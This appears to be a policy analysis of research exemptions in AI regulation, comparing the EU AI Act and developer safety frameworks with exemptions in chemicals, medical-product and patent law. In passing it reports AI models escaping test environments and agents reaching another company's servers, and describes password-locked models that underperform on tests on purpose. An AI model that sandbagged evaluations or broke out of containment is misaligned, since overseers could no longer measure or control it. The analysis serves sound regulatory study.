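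In October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress declined to create a copyright exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The office found that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from AI companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Developers can address these obstacles more directly by choosing to authorise research. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, published standard wording that developers can adopt to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised.

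Under OpenAI's terms for vetted organisations, by contrast, a member must cover the costs, without a cap, if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and harms a third party. The terms exempt only government bodies that the law forbids to accept such a clause. A private university might reasonably hesitate to accept this liability for one doctoral project.

### Triggers in safety frameworks

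A safety framework is a published policy that governs the developer rather than its customers. It sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what precautions it will take at each level of capability. Early frameworks focused on public release, but developers have since extended them to models used internally.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The "Critical" requirement has already affected work on Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI slowed that work in August 2026 after finding major advances in coding and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Axios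 reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to vetted defenders that month, had reached only "High".

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risks are acceptable) before the public launch of a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also requires one before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Pistillo finds similar thresholds for automated AI research in several developers' policies. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

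In February 2026, Anthropic added a regular schedule for its risk reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. The reports also cover unreleased models that could add significantly to the risk. The schedule does not depend on anyone deciding when research has become deployment, but a model could be in internal use for months before the next report.

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, the company would not release a high-risk model and would limit access to a core research team. If the risk was critical, it would stop development and restrict access to a small number of experts. Its 2026 framework, as Pistillo quotes it, defines internal deployment as covering models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". By that definition, a model is no longer internal once Meta gives a university access to it. Other writers count a model as internal even if a few outside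 experts can use it.

These four frameworks have no research exemption comparable to Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act, because their main thresholds depend on what a model can do. A small model that researchers train with a deliberate bias is too weak to reach them. A copy of a frontier model without its safeguards is as capable as the original, so the thresholds should apply to it even if researchers made it only for testing. But OpenAI says it will evaluate models it plans to release and significant agents, including agents it uses only internally. A capable research model in neither group might not be tested until someone proposed a new use for it.

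### Who changes and checks the terms

Developers can rewrite most of these terms on their own. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes a yearly revision to reflect new capabilities and customers' feedback. The access programmes change much faster. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing any products that members wanted to build for customers, according to an earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. By early December, it was accepting some defensive ones.

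Such changes can disrupt research. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered vetted users "preview access" to a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI will remove the model from its programming interface on 1 February 2027. Researchers who published results based on the model, and their critics, will then be unable to repeat the experiments through that interface.

Hidden restrictions are worse because they can distort results unnoticed. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that Anthropic had planned to covertly limit how much its model Fable 5 would help people develop competing AI models. A researcher measuring the model's skill at such work could have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability. After researchers objected, Anthropic agreed to make the limits visible.

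Changes to safety frameworks are more formal. Anthropic's board approves them, while at OpenAI an internal safety group advises the company's leaders and a board committee oversees the process. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to justify material changes within 30 days. It has no similar rule for usage policies or access programmes.

Outside checks also focus on the models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among the organisations that test its models. The company's own Safeguards Team enforces the usage policy. A researcher denied verified access can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic offers no external appeal.

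## Research exemptions for chemicals, medical products and patents

AI developers decide who counts as a researcher under their own policies. In chemicals, medicine and patent law, an agency or a court makes the final decision. Some of the exemptions in these fields are old enough that companies have found their weaknesses.

### Two exemptions in EU chemicals law

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must normally register it by giving the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) data on its hazards and uses. The most worrying substances may also need authorisation, and restrictions limit how companies can make, sell or use others. ECHA's *Guidance on Scientific Research and Development* (2017) explains how REACH treats two kinds of research.

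| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Under 1 tonne a year | No fixed limit, but only what the research needs |
| Notice before starting | None | The substance, its hazards, the quantity, and customers' names and addresses, with a fee |
| Duration | No limit | Five years, with a possible extension |
| Authorisation and restrictions | Do not apply | Apply, unless the rules for that substance make an exception |

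Scientific research must also take place under controlled conditions, for example with access limited to qualified people and waste collected properly. The limit applies to the whole organisation that makes or imports the substance. A university that made 30 kilograms in each of 40 laboratories would exceed the limit, with a total of 1.2 tonnes.

ECHA interprets "scientific research" broadly to include routine quality control and diagnostic testing at laboratory scale, as well as product development involving less than a tonne a year. Small amounts used under controlled conditions are therefore exempt for almost any purpose.

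Sharing a substance does not end this exemption, but the EU's separate labelling rules may then apply. Under those rules, a university that sends a sample to another institute is placing it on the market, so it must classify the substance and, if it is hazardous, label it and supply a safety data sheet. Under Article 2(6) of the AI Act, by contrast, uploading a model may end the whole exemption. Chemicals law only requires the sender to pass on what it knows about the hazards, and a university could do the same when it shares a model.

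A company can normally start product-oriented research two weeks after notifying ECHA. Only its staff and the staff of listed customers may handle the substance. Nobody may supply it to the general public, inside or outside the EU, even as part of a finished article. The company must track every quantity, including what it loses in processing, and ECHA can demand regular reports or set limits. When the exemption ends, the company must either register the substance or collect the remainder for disposal.

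The same substance can be exempt from registration in one use and not in another. ECHA gives the example of a company that makes 11 tonnes a year and uses 2 for research. The company notifies ECHA of the 2 tonnes and registers the other 9.

A company that wants more than five years has to describe what it has achieved and what it still plans to do. ECHA consults the national authorities and can then grant up to five more years, or up to ten if the substance is used only to develop medicines or never placed on the market.

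The initial check is weak because ECHA verifies that the notification is complete and the fee paid, but not that the work is really research. A company could pass off ordinary production as a trial for some time. However, inspectors can check deliveries against the customer list, and any delivery to an unlisted customer breaks the rules, whatever its purpose.

### Scale and purpose in AI research

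Pistillo draws on these definitions for tests of scale and purpose under Article 2(6) of the AI Act. On this reading, scientific research would normally take place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and aim to experiment and analyse rather than to improve a product.

One of Pistillo's examples of science is a set of OpenAI models, similar in design to the outdated GPT-2, in which researchers forced most of the weights to zero to make the computations easier to follow. Another is a Google DeepMind model, built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. The examples of product-oriented research include training methods that fix vulnerabilities in existing AI systems. Oddly, this means that a laboratory that deliberately gives a model a hidden fault is doing exempt science, while one that repairs a fault in a chatbot has to rely instead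 on Article 2(8), which applies only until the repaired version is in use.

Pistillo objects to the test of scale because pure science can be enormous. The Large Hadron Collider is one example, and the EU's Human Brain Project was another. Advanced AI could support more projects of this size, which the EU might want to encourage. The GDPR also describes scientific research without referring to scale.

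The one-tonne limit restricts how much of a substance could reach people or the environment, so the objection works only if scale means the size of the project. Nobody outside the laboratory handles the collider. By the same logic, a very large model on an isolated server could count as laboratory scale, while a small one on a public website would not. The requirement of controlled conditions may therefore suit AI better than the size limit. The test environments that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of in 2026 would not have met that requirement, however scientific the tests were.

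Chemicals law supports the purpose test less than Pistillo suggests, because REACH treats product development involving less than a tonne of a substance as scientific research. The AI Act itself provides a better argument for excluding commercial projects from Article 2(6), because it requires science to be the "sole purpose" and deals with product-oriented research separately.

### Finding a substitute for the tonne

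A laboratory that uses up its kilogram of solvent has to get more, but it can copy a model's weights without limit. The 8-billion-parameter model from the running example takes up about 16 gigabytes in a common format and fits on a memory stick. A limit on quantity would have to apply to something other than copies, such as computing power, users or access.

Computing power is a poor choice for a model of this size. At about two operations per parameter for each token, reading a job application of 1,000 tokens takes

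2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP.

At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second assumed earlier, one H100 chip could process 25 applications a second, or more than two million a day. Training the model took 100,000 chip-hours. The research in this example therefore needs far more computing power than the product, whereas chemical research usually needs far less material than full production. A cap on computing power low enough to stop a company from screening two million applicants would have been far too low for the university to train the model.

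A limit on the number of users works better when each user mainly affects themselves. The first 1,000 testers of Anthropic's browser extension were the people most at risk from it. A single employer using the hiring tool could reject thousands of applicants, so the limit would have to count applicants instead.

A customer list like REACH's would work well for models that stay on the developer's servers, and the vetted cybersecurity programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI already work in a similar way. It would work badly for weights that researchers download, because a developer cannot easily verify that a laboratory has deleted every copy, whereas a chemical company can collect leftover drums. LLaMA's weights leaked even though Meta had approved each recipient.

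### Trials of unapproved drugs and devices

American law generally prohibits companies from shipping a new drug between states until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. To test one on people, a company or university files an investigational new drug application, which contains the results of animal tests, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee, known as an institutional review board, must also approve the plan and review the trial at least once a year. Participants normally have to give informed consent.

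Drug trials expose more people as evidence accumulates. The first phase typically involves 20 to 80 people, the second no more than several hundred, and the third up to several thousand. The organisation running the trial has 15 days to report any serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. It may not promote the drug as safe or effective, or begin ordinary sales, until the drug is approved. The FDA can halt the trial at any time.

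Medical devices have a similar exemption. A trial that poses a significant risk needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee, while most others need only the committee's approval. The device must carry a warning that federal law limits it to investigational use. Its labelling may not describe it as safe or effective for the purpose under study, according to FDA's *Distribution of In Vitro Diagnostic Products Labeled for Research Use Only* (2013).

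These safeguards depend on researchers following the plan. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants, and had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia level was above the plan's limit. The university and the head of its gene therapy institute held shares in a company with an interest in the research. The FDA had the plan on file, but learned only after Gelsinger's death that the researchers had departed from it.

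The AI Act's rules on real-world testing already resemble this system. The approach suits the hiring tool, because the tool has one purpose and the company can identify the applicants in a trial. It suits the university's language model less well. A drug's effects on 80 patients help predict its effects on the next 800, but the next 800 users of a general-purpose model may use it in ways nobody has tested. Consent is also of little use when a system affects outsiders, as when OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

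### "Research use only" labels

The FDA has a lighter exemption for laboratory tests on samples such as blood or tumour tissue. A manufacturer can ship a test without approval while it is still in the laboratory phase of development if it is labelled "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Instruments and chemicals used for other research, such as looking for a gene linked to a disease, can carry the same label. The manufacturer does not have to file a plan or notify anyone of each study.

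These products can reach patients through clinical laboratories, which may use research-only components in tests they develop themselves. For many years, the FDA mostly chose not to enforce its device rules against such laboratory-developed tests. It tried to change this with a 2024 rule, but a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The government let the appeal deadline pass in May 2025, according to Mondaq's *What to watch potential increase in enforcement of RUO diagnostics*.

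The FDA infers the manufacturer's intent from all the circumstances, including the product's design, advertising and distribution, and does not accept the label as proof of what the product is for. Instructions for mixing and storing chemicals are usually consistent with research, whereas advice on what a result means for a patient is not. The FDA also sees evidence of clinical intent when salespeople routinely visit laboratories that do no research, or when the manufacturer helps a laboratory validate a test for diagnosing patients.

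Agena Bioscience, a company in San Diego, sold a panel for finding mutations in colon cancer under a research-only label. In a warning letter, FDA's *Agena Bioscience, Inc* (2024), the agency listed evidence that the panel was for clinical use:

- Shipping records showed deliveries to clinical testing laboratories.
- The user guide explained how to interpret the reports.
- The website advertised the detection of "clinically relevant variants" and carried a hospital system's testimonial.
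- A manager admitted that the company sold its equipment and panels to firms that test patients' samples for diagnosis.

In 2021, Agena warned customers, including a hospital in Texas, that some batches could miss three of the mutations. It did not report this to the FDA, although the rules for medical devices require it. The FDA may not learn of a fault in a research-only product even when hospitals already have the product.

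A year later, the agency sent a similar letter to a German company, DRG Instruments GmbH (FDA, *DRG Instruments GmbH*, 2025). DRG's buyers had signed statements that they would use its test only for research. The FDA was not persuaded, because the buyers were in the business of clinical analysis and nothing indicated that they also did research. According to Mondaq, DRG's website described the test as one patients could also perform.

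The FDA's 2011 draft guidance would have allowed enforcement against a manufacturer that knew, or had reason to know, that a laboratory was using its research-only test on patients. The Gray Sheet's *Knowledge Is Not Enough For Enforcement In FDA’s Final Research-Use Dx Guidance* reports that the agency dropped this provision from the final guidance after public comments. RAPS (2013), a professional body for regulatory specialists, notes that clinical use can still count as one of the circumstances the FDA considers. The change is fair to manufacturers that cannot control their customers, but it also rewards those that avoid asking how their tests are used.

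Enforcement has been rare. Before the Agena letter, the FDA had gone more than five years without sending one to a manufacturer of research-only tests. It has acted more often against online sellers of peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject to lose weight or build muscle. Douglas (2026), in *People are injecting ‘research use only’ peptides from random websites*, describes this grey market from the viewpoint of a competing pharmacy operator. In August 2026, the FDA sent warning letters to five sellers, including *Royal Peptides LLC* (FDA, 2026). The sellers' labels ruled out human use, but their websites gave injection instructions and dose calculators, according to *Federal Regulators And State Boards Crack Down On RUO Peptides* (Legal 500, 2026). In an earlier criminal case that also involved fraud, a chief executive received 70 months in prison.

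Legal 500 also describes a notice from Alabama's medical board reminding doctors that they must buy drugs from suppliers licensed by the state's pharmacy board. The rule puts a duty on the professional who turns a research product into treatment, so it works even if nobody can find the seller. In AI, the doctor's closest counterpart is the company that builds the hiring tool.

Regulators could judge a research-only licence for an AI model in the same way. If the university published its language model "for research only" but also wrote a guide for employers on ranking applicants, the guide would be better evidence of its intent than the licence. Signed promises from users would help the university only if its other conduct matched them. The FDA's approach already covers some AI products. Holland & Knight (2024) warned that AI-assisted research platforms might not be able to rely on a research-only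 label.

Two kinds of evidence would be harder to find for open models. The FDA can read shipping records and customer lists, but a repository may have little information about who downloads a file. A colon cancer panel has an obvious medical use, whereas regulators could infer almost nothing from a general-purpose model's design about how its makers expect people to use it.

### Experiments with patented inventions

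Patent exemptions let researchers use someone else's invention without permission. Researchers do not have to notify anyone, and they usually invoke an exemption only after the patent holder sues.

American judges have recognised a defence for experimental use since 1813 but have made it very narrow. The physicist John Madey ran a laser laboratory at Duke University, and he sued when Duke kept using equipment covered by his patents after he left. In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit limited the defence to work done "solely for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". It held that research furthers a university's legitimate business, which includes educating students and attracting grants, even if the university makes no profit. Wernick and Meding's broad reading of "commercial activity" in the AI Act would likewise treat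 a university's ordinary professional work as business.

The decision seems to have stopped little research. *View from the Bench* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2005), a survey of academic biomedical scientists, found that only 5% regularly checked for relevant patents and that none had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent. Universities could carry on mainly because patent holders rarely sued them. Universities that publish AI models in the EU may be in a similar position, since enforcement against them seems unlikely, but they too would be relying on others not to act against them rather than on a legal right.

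European patent law exempts more research. The agreement that created the Unified Patent Court, which covers many EU countries, exempts experiments "relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". This generally protects people who study an invention, but not those who use it as a tool to study something else. The AI Act's scientific exemption likewise does not cover commercial systems that researchers merely use.

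Wolters Kluwer's *Between labs and algorithms* argues that the European exemption assumes research led by humans in a laboratory and does not define which acts it allows. The exemption also gives patent holders no safeguards, although they can rarely see whether someone is using a patented method inside software. The article suggests borrowing clearer definitions and safeguards from copyright's text-and-data-mining exception, but warns that extending the patent exemption to AI training could make it much broader.

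A wider American exemption covers work towards drug approval. In 1984, the Federal Circuit ruled that Bolar, a maker of generic drugs, could not test a patented sleeping pill before the patent expired. Later that year, Congress exempted uses "reasonably related" to preparing information for the FDA. The Supreme Court held in *Merck v. Integra* (2005) that the exemption can include early laboratory work and experiments whose results never reach the FDA. Companies can therefore do years of research under the exemption, but they infringe the patent if they start ordinary sales before it expires.

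*Edwards v. Meril* (2024) concerned the limits of this exemption. Meril, an Indian manufacturer, brought two demonstration heart valves to a medical conference in San Francisco while preparing for an American clinical trial. The valves stayed in a bag, and Meril offered none for sale. The Federal Circuit held, with one judge dissenting, that bringing them was reasonably related to recruiting doctors for the trial and that any commercial motive was irrelevant.

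The AI Act's scientific exemption depends on a developer's "sole purpose", which is harder to prove than the American test's reasonable connection between an activity and an application for approval. But the American test requires an approval to apply for. Most AI models need none, so a developer could not point to a regulator's requirements to show why it needed a particular experiment. Meril also took its valves home after the conference, whereas an AI laboratory that presents a model at a conference often publishes the weights as well and cannot take them back.

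## Two ways a research exemption fails

Older research exemptions have failed in opposite directions. Sellers of injectable peptides used a research-only label to sell to the public, while *Madey v. Duke* left ordinary university research with almost no protection from patent claims. AI rules can fail in the same ways. A company can keep a deployed system out of the rules by calling it research, or scientists can abandon useful work because they fear duties written for products. Lawmakers who tighten an exemption to stop such companies will usually discourage more scientists too, so it matters how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

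### Avoiding the AI Act without breaking it

*Red Teaming AI Policy* uses the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. Its taxonomy includes only moves that comply with the AI Act's wording but defeat its purpose and benefit the company. Such moves could save companies money, since the paper cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover give companies a reason to stay within the Act's wording.

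A company can try to stay outside the Act. It could have a person approve whatever the software suggests, then argue that the product is not autonomous enough to be an AI system. People tend to follow such suggestions, so the approval step might barely reduce the risk. But the company's argument looks weak, because the Act's definition covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among a system's outputs. A company could also run the software abroad and have staff there make the final decisions about people in the EU, so that arguably only a human decision crosses the border.

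A firm could also use exemptions to hire scarce researchers for exempt work and patent the results to keep competitors away, then accept the Act's duties once it dominates the market. It could publish an open-source model that is too expensive for most others to run. These moves harm competition more than safety, because the firm must still comply when it starts selling a regulated product. A more serious problem arises if a firm lets one team do both research and product work and avoids asking where the team's data and models end up. Unregulated work could then reach the public without anyone deciding to release it.

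A company that cannot escape the Act may still aim for a category with lighter duties. It could market a teaching product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools. It could choose tests on which its model does badly, so that the model seems too weak to pose systemic risk. Researchers have shown that developers could train a model to underperform on a test unless the user enters a password. A provider might also describe its system's intended purpose narrowly, because a customer who changes that purpose can take over the provider's duties.

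### Partnerships between companies and universities

The legal scholar Liane Colonna criticised the research exemption in 2023, while the Act was still a proposal. According to *The AI Act’s Research Exemption* (2023), Aalborg University's announcement of a seminar on her paper, she argued that legislators had overlooked how often modern research involves both public and private bodies. This created openings for regulatory arbitrage, in which someone exploits a legal gap to escape stricter rules. Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), in *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, summarise her prediction that companies will work with public institutions to benefit from exemptions designed for public goods, such as new knowledge.

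Under the final Act, a university partner adds little while a company is developing a product in the laboratory, because Article 2(8) already exempts that work. A partner is more useful when the company wants to test the system on the public, since only Article 2(6) can exempt real-world testing. A company and a hospital could present a trial as pure science and skip the approval that Article 60 requires, although other laws on medical research would still apply. The "sole purpose" requirement would be their main obstacle, since a single email about a planned product could undermine the claim. Critics of data laundering point out that copyright law gives companies a stronger reason to seek a non-profit partner, because research organisations can ignore opt-outs.

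Many partnerships between scientists and companies have an innocent explanation. Some public funders require scientists to work with a company, even when the research has no clear application at the start, according to *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026). If regulators denied the exemption to every mixed project, those scientists would lose it because they met their funder's terms.

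### Imagined strategies in medical AI

Meszaros and colleagues also describe four ways a developer might use real patients or live data without following the Act's rules on real-world testing:

- A Belgian company collects data to train a model, then hires an Indian company to test the model on patients in India.
- Developers say they are testing in a simulation, but keep adding small amounts of live data to it.
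- A company splits a diagnostic platform into three systems. It submits the one that prepares images for real-world testing and keeps the two diagnostic models in the laboratory, where they can benefit indirectly from the test.
- A device in a hospital room sends conversations between patients and doctors to the laboratory, which tests its predictions without showing them to the hospital.

The researchers call these strategies hypothetical and say that using them would probably break the Act if they affected people in the EU. That reassurance is less convincing for the Indian trial, because both the patients and the results could be outside the EU. The Act might still apply to the Belgian company as a deployer, but only if it used the system under its own authority. Otherwise, patients in India would bear the risks of testing a product that the company might later sell in Europe.

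The silent device is a harder case because honest researchers also test diagnostic systems cautiously by running them in the background, where the output cannot influence treatment. Meszaros and colleagues think the legal answer depends on the system's intended purpose. A silent trial of a diagnostic tool may count as real-world testing even if no doctor sees the output, whereas a check of the hardware or data connection may count as development. A strict reading would stop a company from quietly using a ward as a test site. It would also require a careful hospital team to get the same approval and consent as a team whose system was already advising doctors.

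### What companies have actually done

Most of these moves remain hypothetical, and the best-documented cases come from other areas of law.

| Move | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Presenting commercial activity as research | Observed in whaling and in sales of research-only medical products |
| Letting research data slip into commercial use | Observed in AI, but not as a way around the AI Act |
| Relying on the location of servers | Google tried this against an Illinois biometric privacy claim, but the court refused to dismiss the case |
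| Passing duties to a customer | Microsoft argued under the GDPR that schools were responsible for informing students about their data |
| Making a model underperform on tests | Possible in experiments; Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests in a similar way |
| Adding a human reviewer to escape the definition of AI | Hypothetical under the AI Act |
| The four strategies for medical AI | Hypothetical |

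The whaling case is the closest to a false claim of research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites an account of Japan killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research", partly because the size of the planned catch did not fit the programme's stated aims. A regulator would find it harder to make that comparison for a general-purpose model, since almost any amount of training can serve some scientific question.

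*Red Teaming AI Policy* acknowledged in 2025 that there was little documented avoidance of the AI Act itself. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Act applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028, so there has been little to avoid. The dispute that Euronews called the first enforcement test concerns models that escaped from tests, not a company disguising a product as research. Successful avoidance may also stay hidden, because nobody has to notify a regulator before relying on Article 2(6) or 2(8).

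### Evidence that rules deter research

The GDPR is the closest precedent for rules that deter research, even though it regulates research more lightly. Wernick and Meding cite studies that describe difficulties for biomedical research, cancer research and data science. They also cite a study in which only about a sixth of doctors said they were "very familiar" with the GDPR's provisions, well after it became law. Bizzaro and Napolitano argue that the GDPR's research provisions have seldom worked well in practice, and that safeguards such as anonymisation and proportionality assessments often became bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions and in health research. They fear that the AI Act will push scientists towards projects that are easy to approve, and that some approvals will come too late for the results to matter.

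Based on this precedent, Wernick and Meding estimate that the probability of the AI Act influencing research "could be higher than 50%". This is a modest claim, since making even a few laboratories more careful about what they upload would count as influence. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it does not measure how much research would be lost. The comparison is also limited because the GDPR applies as soon as a researcher collects personal data, whereas the AI Act does not apply to most laboratory work until release. The Act should therefore affect what researchers publish more than what they choose to study.

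In the American survey, no biomedical scientist had abandoned a project over a patent, which gives some reason to doubt that legal risk stops much research. But a scientist can ignore a patent without asking anyone, while releasing a model may require approval from a university's lawyers. Wernick and Meding expect lawyers who oversee high-stakes projects to err on the side of caution.

The drug industry has argued for a broad reading of the exemptions. Pinsent Masons' *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question* reports that the industry body EFPIA considers AI systems exempt if companies use them "solely for the purpose of medicines R&D". EFPIA warns that the duties for high-risk systems could discourage innovation and says existing medicines law and guidance from the European Medicines Agency would be enough.

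EFPIA's reading goes beyond Article 2(6), which does not cover general commercial systems that a company uses for research. The argument about existing law is stronger, at least for some uses. A model that proposes a new molecule cannot harm a patient until the drug has passed laboratory tests and entered a regulated trial, but a model that selects patients for a trial affects them immediately.

Nobody appears to have measured how much research the AI Act deters. Researchers could survey laboratories about models they decided not to publish, but the survey could easily miss a cautious team that never trained a model.

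### Comparing the costs

Without good data, lawmakers can at least be clear about what they are comparing. Exempting a project is worthwhile when

C > p × H

C is the compliance cost that the exemption saves, p is the chance that the exemption leads to unregulated use, and H is the expected harm from that use, counting only harm that compliance would have prevented. If the duties would make a team abandon its research, C should be the value of that research, which could be much higher than the cost of the paperwork.

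Suppose a university team spends €200,000 on a small classifier that marks school essays. At the 17% estimate, compliance would cost €34,000. Suppose also that a school has a 1% chance of using the classifier without anyone meeting the Act's duties, and that it would then misgrade 2,000 pupils at an average cost of €500 each. The other example is a frontier model with much higher compliance costs and much greater potential harm. Apart from the 17%, all the figures are invented.

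| | Small classifier | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (C) | €34,000 | €20 million |
| Chance of unregulated use (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harm from that use (H) | €1 million | €10 billion |
| p × H | €10,000 | €100 million |
| Net effect of an exemption | €24,000 gain | €80 million loss |
| Highest chance at which an exemption breaks even | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The frontier model costs about 600 times as much as the classifier to bring into compliance, but could do 10,000 times as much harm. If the chance of unregulated use is between 0.2% and 3.4% for both, lawmakers should exempt the classifier and regulate the frontier model.

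A single exemption for both could look successful because it produces a net gain, even though exempting only the classifiers would do better. If there were 5,000 such classifiers for each frontier model, exempting both would gain €120 million from the classifiers and lose €80 million from the frontier model, for a net gain of €40 million. Exempting only the classifiers would keep the full €120 million. Regulating everything would avoid the loss but give up the gain, and thousands of small teams would bear the cost.

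These results depend heavily on the estimate of harm. If the frontier model's expected harm were €1 billion instead of €10 billion, p × H would be €10 million and an exemption would be worthwhile. Developers have a reason to prefer low estimates, because an exemption saves them the compliance costs while other people suffer most of the harm. Model size is also an imperfect guide to harm, as in the case of small biology models.

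The chance of unregulated use can also change during a project. Suppose the university team puts its classifier online with a simple interface that any teacher can use, and the chance rises from 1% to 5%. The expected harm is then €50,000, more than the €34,000 saved, so the exemption is no longer worthwhile even though the model has not changed.

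## How to draw an exemption that ends when deployment begins

In the last example, the essay classifier became riskier once any teacher could use it through a website, even though its weights had not changed. An exemption that ended at that point would have protected the research while leaving the classifier's use in schools subject to the AI Act. Lawmakers have several tools for drawing such an exemption, but each fails in some cases, so they would probably have to combine several.

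### Exposure instead of purpose

A trigger based on exposure starts the duties when a system can affect people outside the project. Lawmakers could measure exposure by the number of users, by outsiders' access or by effects on real people.

The EU's Digital Services Act already uses user counts, giving online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. None of the AI laws described earlier ends a research exemption at a number of users. A rule for research previews would need a much lower number and would have to work in advance. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, so a regulator waiting for a monthly count would have acted too late. The rule could instead require a developer to close registration at 10,000 users until it met the duties. User counts also work badly for weights that people download, and for systems like the hiring tool that mainly affect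 people other than their users.

Access by outsiders is an easier trigger to observe. The American state laws already define deployment this way, with an exception for evaluators. But under this trigger, internal use doesn't end the exemption, however long it lasts.

A test based on effects would also cover internal use. Duties would begin before a system first influenced a decision about someone who had not agreed to take part, or first acted on computers outside the developer's control. If duties began only after harm, OpenAI's would have started when its agents were already inside Hugging Face's servers. The test's main weakness is that often only the developer knows what a system can reach.

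None of these measures requires lawmakers to agree on what counts as science. Wyber describes how hard that is in the European Parliament, which is debating the Commission's proposed definition for the GDPR. Aura Salla, one of the two lead negotiators, follows the OECD's template for research and development. The other, Marina Kaljurand, would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest and delete the sentence that allows commercial aims. Some amendments would confirm that training and testing AI can be research, others would exclude it, and some members want no definition. Wyber, whose organisation represents researchers and libraries, prefers a clear definition to case-by-case decisions.

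A university's hiring demo could meet several of these definitions and still rank real applicants. The definition matters more in data protection law, where people are exposed as soon as researchers collect their data.

### Caps on scale

A cap exempts work below a certain size, which lawmakers can measure in money as well as computing power. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Regulators can audit spending through invoices. But a limit in dollars, like one in FLOP, misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes cheaper.

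Developers can also make computing power hard to count. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of a developer that spreads training across many devices, some of them inaccessible, and so would have a reasonable excuse for not knowing how much computing power it used. The paper suggests that technical standards should specify how to count in such cases.

California's yearly review of its thresholds is one way to keep a cap up to date. Goodwin (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as comments from academics and industry. According to Brookings, SB 53 also creates a consortium, CalCompute, to explore public computing infrastructure for research. If such projects grew large enough, academics would lose the protection that small budgets now give them, and universities may then need the review.

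A cap is based on the effort of building a model, which is a weak guide to how many people the model will affect. A cap therefore works better for adding duties to very large projects than for deciding which projects are exempt.

### Notice, containment and ethics review

Under a notification rule, a developer would tell a regulator what it was building, who had access and when the work should end. The exemption would lapse on that date unless the developer renewed it. EU chemicals law gives product-oriented research five years, but one or two would suit AI better because models change quickly. The regulator could not check most notices when they arrived, but an inspector could later compare a dated description with what the developer had done. The duty to notify should begin only when a project gives outsiders access or staff start using an unreleased model in ordinary work, because a regulator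 could not read a notice for every student project.

Containment is a sensible condition for research on agents. Developers might have to run dangerous tests without internet access, keep logs and limit who can copy the weights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an agent's escape ends the exemption automatically. An automatic rule is simple, but it gives developers a reason to hide small escapes. They would have less reason to hide them if they lost the exemption only for poor precautions or late reporting, but courts would have to decide which precautions were adequate.

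Ethics review could identify risks that engineers overlook, but Recital 25 of the AI Act states only that research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. Wernick and Meding argue that legislators who want to control the spread of dangerous knowledge should use safeguards that fit the research process rather than duties written for manufacturers.

Existing ethics committees may not be ready for this task. Under American rules on human subjects, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as a research risk. A committee following those rules would ask whether pupils had agreed to the use of their essays, but not what schools might later do with the classifier.

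### Duties for whoever builds the product

An exemption is safer if someone else takes on the duties when research becomes a product. The AI Act already does this in part, since a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. The European Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on "substantial modification", the point at which someone who changes a high-risk system becomes its provider.

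*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how a company could stay below that point. The company could steer a system with written instructions and a few examples instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. This argument might help a company that adapted a system already sold for hiring, but it would not help the company in the running example, which gave a general model its high-risk purpose. Lawmakers could rule out the argument by giving the duties to whoever offers a system for ranking applicants, regardless of how they adapted it.

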